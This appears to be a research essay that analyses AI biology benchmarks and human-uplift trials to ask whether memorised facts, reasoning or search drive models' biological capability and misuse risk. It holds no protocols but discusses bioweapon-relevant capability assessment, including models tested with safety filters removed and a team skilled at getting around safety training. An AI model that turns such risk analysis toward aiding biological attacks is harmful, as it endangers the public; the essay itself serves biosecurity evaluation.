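In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at its highest thinking setting, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any specialist who had taken it. On World Class Biology it scored 53.2% and beat everyone except one specialist who had answered only two questions.

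The table compares GPT-5.5's virology score with those of other models. The older scores come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the last one from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Release | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
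| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

Both tests are newer than GPT-4. The nearest stand-in for a 2023 model is GPT-4o, from May 2024, which recalled slightly fewer rare facts than GPT-4 on Li's test. TakeOverBench ranks it below GPT-4.5, so it scored no more than about 28% in virology. There is no similar stand-in for a 2023 model on World Class Biology.

The virology test's scoring exaggerates small improvements, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had six statements and a model judged each one independently, GPT-4.5's score of 28% would require 81% accuracy per statement, since 0.81<sup>6</sup> is about 0.28. GPT-5.5's score of 52% would require about 90%, only nine points more. The average human specialist, who scored 22.1%, would be judging about 78% of the statements correctly.

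On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from about 19% to 89%. But a model can gain most of those points through reasoning, as o3-mini did despite its poor recall.

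### Comparing models with the same pretraining

One way to separate reasoning from stored facts is to vary how much computing the same model uses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but with extra parallel computing while it answers. Both versions therefore store the same facts. OpenAI tested them on biochemistry problems such as predicting the products of a chemical reaction.

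| Model | Biochemistry problems | Li's test of rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.3% | not given |

GPT-5.5 recalled many more rare facts than GPT-5.4, but its biochemistry score was only about one point higher. Using more computation to answer added another seven points. The biochemistry problems require predictions, so they probably depend more on thinking than a test of specialist facts would. OpenAI also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase over GPT-5 in biological capabilities relevant to national security.

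The virology scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scored at least 16 points higher. It also beat GPT-4.5 by 16 points, although GPT-4.5 came from a much larger pretraining run. The loss figures are for code, so they don't prove that GPT-4o and o3 knew the same biology. But GPT-4.5's lower score is hard to explain if the test mainly measures how many facts a model learned in pretraining.

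GPT-4.5 matched the reasoning models on OpenAI's multiple-choice virology test. The Virology Capabilities Test requires a model to check every statement, which reasoning models may do more thoroughly.

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models recalled 6.9% less on average when researchers made them answer factual questions without reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, for every model and set of questions tested. The less capable models gained most, perhaps because they had more stored facts that they couldn't otherwise produce. When reasoning raises a model's score, the gain may therefore come from better recall rather than better logic.

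*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) separates the two effects by supplying the facts. The researchers extracted relevant facts from the reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and gave them to weaker models along with the science questions. With those facts, models without reasoning training outscored their reasoning-trained versions, which didn't get the facts, by at least 10%. When the researchers asked about the facts directly, models with and without training in mathematical reasoning recalled them about equally well, so reasoning training evidently hadn't added many facts. However, choosing which facts matter is part of solving a problem, and DeepSeek-R1 had already done that for the weaker models.

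Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, go further and argue that reasoning helps with short science problems mainly by helping models recall what they know. They built 144 pairs of problems that need the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the acidity of a solution. Both require a model to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate. The researchers credited better reasoning when a reasoning model improved on both problems in a pair, and knowledge when it improved on only one. By this measure, 63 of 69 improvements (91%) depended on knowledge.

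That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose thinking corrects one answer in 20 at random, for reasons unrelated to knowledge. It would correct exactly one problem in 9.5% of pairs and both in 0.25%, so the method would count over 97% of the improvements as knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, but pure chance could produce a figure as high as theirs. More usefully, they found that turning reasoning on and off in the same model changed accuracy by less than five points in every subject. This suggests that thinking matters much less on short, standard problems than on GPT-5.5's biochemistry set.

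Memorised facts help less on tasks that supply new data. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a test in which models analyse biological data files over many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, whereas GPT-5 had solved less than 5% of an earlier version. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but memorised facts alone are very unlikely to explain such an increase.

### Why did GPT-5.5 trail an older model?

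GPT-5.5 outscores GPT-5.2 Pro on the general rare facts in Li's test, 82.6% to 68.8%. But GPT-5.2 Pro scores higher on World Class Biology, 63.2% to 53.2%. This is surprising if the biology test measures rare knowledge, because a model that stores more rare facts should do better on it.

Part of the gap comes from how SecureBio treated refusals. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and its 63.2% covers only those it answered. If refusals count as failures, it scores about 53% (63.2 × 0.84), level with GPT-5.5. SecureBio seems to have already counted refusals as failures in GPT-5.5's 53.2%, because it ranks the model second overall but lists three models ahead of it after correcting for refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions, so its score on those it answered would be about 56% (53.2 / 0.951), seven points below GPT-5.2 Pro's.

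The questions that GPT-5.2 Pro refused may also have been harder than the rest, which would raise its corrected score. But this alone couldn't explain the original ten-point gap, because GPT-5.5 would have had to fail nearly every one of them. Sensitive questions also aren't necessarily harder, as Zephyr-7B's results on the withheld WMDP questions showed.

The remaining seven points roughly match the gain from the Pro setting. Ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on World Class Biology after correction, almost the same as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.2 Pro, like GPT-5.5 Pro, is the ordinary model run with more computing, then extra thinking raised the score by seven points without any new facts. On Li's test, GPT-5.2 Pro gained less than one point over GPT-5.2. Extra thinking therefore seems to help much more on World Class Biology than on a test of isolated facts. This fits SecureBio's description of the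 questions, which involve designing experiments and reasoning about specialised biological mechanisms.

GPT-5.5 scored almost 15 points higher than ordinary GPT-5.2 on general rare facts but no higher on World Class Biology, and this difference needs explaining.

Chance could hide a modest improvement. SecureBio's margin of ±0.6 points for GPT-5.5 seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs. The test has 96 questions, so the choice of questions adds an error of up to five points either way to each score. This error is smaller for the difference between two models that answered the same questions. GPT-5.2 Pro's score is less certain than GPT-5.5's, with a margin of ±3.8 points between runs.

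Filtered training data is another possible explanation, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause. If OpenAI had removed more specialist biology from GPT-5.5's training text, the model could have learned many more facts about towns and bridges without learning more biology. The system card says that OpenAI filters data to reduce potential risks, but doesn't mention biology. A filter for hazardous biology should also have lowered GPT-5.5's scores on practical virology and human pathogens. Yet the model set a record on the Virology Capabilities Test and scored 64.7% on SecureBio's pathogen test, more than any model that refused fewer than a third of the questions.

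The April score of 53.2% may also be too low for the released version of GPT-5.5. SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives that model 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio doesn't explain why this is higher than the April score, but the April test used a slightly different version from the released one, and OpenAI says SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. At 59%, GPT-5.5 would be about three points ahead of GPT-5.2 and four points behind GPT-5.2 Pro.

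Refusals and the Pro setting therefore explain most of the puzzle. GPT-5.5 still improved only slightly, if at all, in rare biology despite its additional general knowledge. It may have learned mostly about other subjects, or the biology questions may depend too much on reasoning for extra facts to help much.

### Questions about findings newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a discovery that nobody had made when its training ended. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, used this principle to build DBench-Bio, a test with new questions every month. They collected abstracts that leading biology journals published after the models' release and used a language model to turn each one into a question and answer. After filtering out unclear questions and minor details, they had 4,231 questions from December 2025 and 3,791 from January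 2026. They then used the same language model to grade the tested models' answers from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the published finding.

Models that scored over 90% on a demanding test of established biology scored poorly on these questions. They often gave a textbook mechanism instead of the specific result. For example, when asked how melatonin reduces inflammation in certain brain cells, one model described melatonin's receptors and its general antioxidant effects, but the study had measured changes in particular genes and signalling molecules.

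Thinking before answering considerably improved the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2, but barely changed those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Giving GPT-5-Mini a tool to search older papers did not significantly improve its score, perhaps because the papers mostly repeated information the model had already learned. The model did better when it could alternate between searching and reasoning.

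Yang and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to make discoveries just by pretraining on more data. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't compare models that differed only in pretraining. They also gave no human expert baseline, and some of the questions have answers that nobody could deduce. In the melatonin study, for example, the activity of one gene fell while the level of its protein stayed the same, and the researchers could learn this only by measuring both.

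Some of the questions also have answers that are older than the models. One is about the main ways cancer cells evade the immune system, which biologists had known for years. Other findings may have appeared in preprints months before the journal published them. DBench-Bio therefore greatly reduces the benefit of stored knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5 had the same parameters with and without thinking, so its improvement with thinking came from making better use of the knowledge already stored in them.

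## Does it matter for risk whether a model has memorised the facts?

A model that can search needs fewer memorised facts, because it can look up what it doesn't know. The specialist facts it learned in pretraining still matter because search doesn't always work. Search is very good at supplying isolated facts but helps less when it isn't clear what to look for. Trials with human participants also suggest that having the right information is often not enough, because people and models can both use it wrongly.

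### Looking facts up

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, with web browsing, the reasoning model o3 scored 95.4% on SimpleQA and ChatGPT agent, which can use websites and run code on a user's behalf, scored 91.4%. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% from memory. Errors in the answer key may partly explain ChatGPT agent's lower score. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the key, such as answers based on inaccurate Wikipedia pages.

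Searching helps more when a task needs several facts. The chance of getting ten independent facts all right is about 1% at 62.5% accuracy and about 62% at 95.4%.

Search can also find facts that few models would have memorised. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions from World Class Biology that depend on a thorough literature search, including some whose answers are in a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. But one would expect retrieval to help most with facts that appear in a single publication.

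Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, can now do this kind of research cheaply. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test that gave several models a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, along with tools for finding and reading papers. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the reports. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each got 85%, and Claude Opus 5 got 75%. DeepSeek's report took less than four minutes and cost five cents. The ranking means little because there was only one question and one grader, and Kimi got only 75% at a lower effort setting. Still, open models with search can evidently write a good report on a specialist subject.

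Retrieval also limits what developers can achieve by filtering training data. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, so keeping a fact out of a model's parameters may make little difference if the model can find it in a published paper.

### Where stored recall still matters

Memorisation matters most clearly when a model runs offline, because it can then use only its parameters and whatever documents the user has saved. This is probably uncommon, since anyone who can download a model can usually download papers too.

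Some facts are hard to search for even with internet access. A measurement may be in a scanned table, for example, or a paper may describe it in words the searcher wouldn't think to use.

It can also be hard to know what to look up. Suppose a beekeeper asks why a colony is shrinking when it has plenty of food. If the cause is a parasite, one search will turn up the treatment, but only after somebody suspects that parasite. A model that has learned the signs of many bee diseases can suggest it immediately, while one that hasn't has to search for "shrinking colony" and work through a long list of causes.

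SecureBio's other results for ChatGPT agent fit this explanation. Even though the agent could search, it failed on 15 troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 also usually got wrong. OpenAI found that the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models on a larger set of 350 virology questions. Searching was unlikely to help much on the Virology Capabilities Test because its writers tried to avoid searchable material. Browsing helped somewhat on OpenAI's own questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, which suggests that some of this know-how is online.

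A model with retrieval can look more capable than it is, because it may find a test's answers instead of working them out. OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lowered that figure after further work to exclude answers the model had found.

Finding the right source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that didn't refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. But it got some details wrong, and the experts thought these mistakes could set back a partly experienced user by months.

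### Two trials with the models of 2023

To find out whether a model's knowledge gives people anything they can't get from the internet, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't. OpenAI and RAND both published such comparisons in January 2024.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students research questions about biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, without browsing. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, mean accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect anything except a very large effect.

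If the biologists really did gain more, it may be because they asked better questions, or because OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse to answer, which the students didn't have.

Participants didn't save time with GPT-4, unlike some of the specialists who tested it before its release, but each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so there was less time to save. Participants' search histories also showed that relevant publications were easier to find than OpenAI had expected, which would leave less for the model to add. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift and stressed that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat.

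In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave people much more time, up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Twelve teams of three wrote plans for fictional attacks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Experts gave each plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for its biology and one for its operations. The researchers combined these by taking the square root of their product, so a plan with scores of 1 and 9 would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The lower score reflects the fact that a plan fails if either half does.

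Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one (3.30 compared with 3.52), a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have raised scores by as much as 0.8 points without the study detecting it. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

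One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the models would supply than of what they knew. But one team that used the model that refused questions told the researchers that it saved time and "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature".

Differences between people seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15, although they had a model. Another extra team, whose members were experts in getting around models' safety training but not in biology, scored highest. Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's biology score mainly to careful reading of research papers. The team's score is less reliable than the others because fewer experts graded it, and those experts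 skipped a group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

The trials suggest that what models knew in 2023 added little to what people could already find online. This is compatible with GPT-4's high score in proxy biology, since a model can know a great deal that is also easy to look up. But both trials tested only research and planning. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result for this reason. Mouton, quoted by DailyAI, also cautioned that future models might close the gap left by the 2023 models.

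### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work, held in summer 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the filters that normally block sensitive biology questions. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and assembling DNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedures.

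The main measure was whether people finished a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished it, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. For example, two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

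The model group did better on more detailed measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

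Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A model's stored knowledge can't fully make up for this if the user has to decide which questions to ask and which answers to trust.

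### How much of the failure was bad advice?

Some people concluded from the trial that hands-on skill was what the novices lacked. To check this, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the models often gave wrong advice.

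They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose pieces from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and do the laboratory work. The first two steps require only a computer, so models should have been able to help.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had also requested extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones.

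| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve of the 60 people succeeded in the laboratory. All 12 were among the 29 who had a sound plan, so the success rate with a sound plan was 41%. It would have been only 21% if 56 people had had one. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who choose the right pieces may also be more careful at the bench. If it did apply to all 60, about 25 would have succeeded had they all chosen correctly.

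Missing facts can't fully explain the wrong advice. The organisers had supplied the details of every piece, and the right combination was specific to the trial, so no model could have memorised it. A model had to know how the joining methods work in general and apply that knowledge to the details supplied. ChatGPT agent could do something similar in July 2025, when it got a perfect score in nearly every run of a related SecureBio design exercise. But that exercise gave it a well-defined problem, whereas novices often wrote poor prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 cope much better with such prompts than those of mid-2025, and avoid several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

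Better advice won't necessarily produce better results, because people still have to follow it and do the work. Bad advice from models also doesn't explain why the internet group struggled. By the original measure, that group requested the right materials about as often as the model group, so people without models probably made similar mistakes. The reanalysis is therefore a more convincing explanation of why models gave so little advantage than of why so few people succeeded.

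### Was knowledge ever the obstacle?

These studies bear on a disagreement about what stops people from misusing biology. Some think knowledge was never the main obstacle, because the relevant science was in print long before language models and the hard parts are obtaining materials and doing the work. The 2024 trials and the rarity of attacks support this view. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 (about 0.02%) involved a biological weapon. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues more generally that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical.

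But attacks would also be rare if few people had knowledge they could use. Mouton and colleagues themselves say that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed in its attempts to make a biological weapon because it understood the organism poorly. In their own study, teams with internet access had weeks to find what they needed and still wrote unworkable plans. Lack of knowledge can remain an obstacle even when information is freely available, if people can't judge the information or fit it together.

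Others think that a lack of knowledge was an important obstacle and that models have already removed it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already raise the risk, and that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses years before chatbots existed. His case suggests that a determined person can achieve a lot with written knowledge, but it isn't evidence that models removed an obstacle.

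The trials count against the claim that models removed the obstacle early. If GPT-4 had removed it, people who used the model should have done clearly better than those who didn't, unless something else was holding both groups back. The novices tested in 2025 had stronger models and met fewer refusals, but most of them still failed. The models do seem to have helped them get started and complete more steps, so the obstacle may have shrunk without disappearing.

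How much a lack of hands-on skill holds people back depends on the skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They consider the need for this kind of expert judgement a real barrier and inexperience with basic techniques a weak one. Active Site's trial partly supports their view. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group finished the whole core sequence, so learning one basic technique is far from enough to complete a project.

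The evidence best fits the view that the obstacle is using knowledge correctly, and that it is still shrinking as models improve. This would explain why GPT-4 added little despite all the biology it had learned, why teams with full internet access wrote bad plans, and why novices in 2025 chose the wrong pieces of DNA when they had all the information they needed. It would also explain why newer models give better advice. On this view, memorised facts still matter, but mainly as background that helps a model identify a problem, choose what to look up and detect answers that can't be right. Most of that background probably comes from textbooks and reviews, and the best models had learned much of it by 2023.

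Developers have begun to test the use of knowledge more directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model estimates how likely each of 21 experiments is to support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the unpublished results, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Good scores on such tests would still be indirect evidence about risk. Turner's separate review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines how far biosecurity tests are from measuring what would happen in the real world.

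Automation may eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build it, prepare its materials, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, and they didn't test whether a novice could use the system for anything dangerous.

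Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. A repeat of Active Site's trial could test this, and adding a third group that received correct written instructions from an expert would make it more informative. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle. If it did much better, and people with the newest models did nearly as well, the main obstacle for novices in 2025 was a lack of correct advice.
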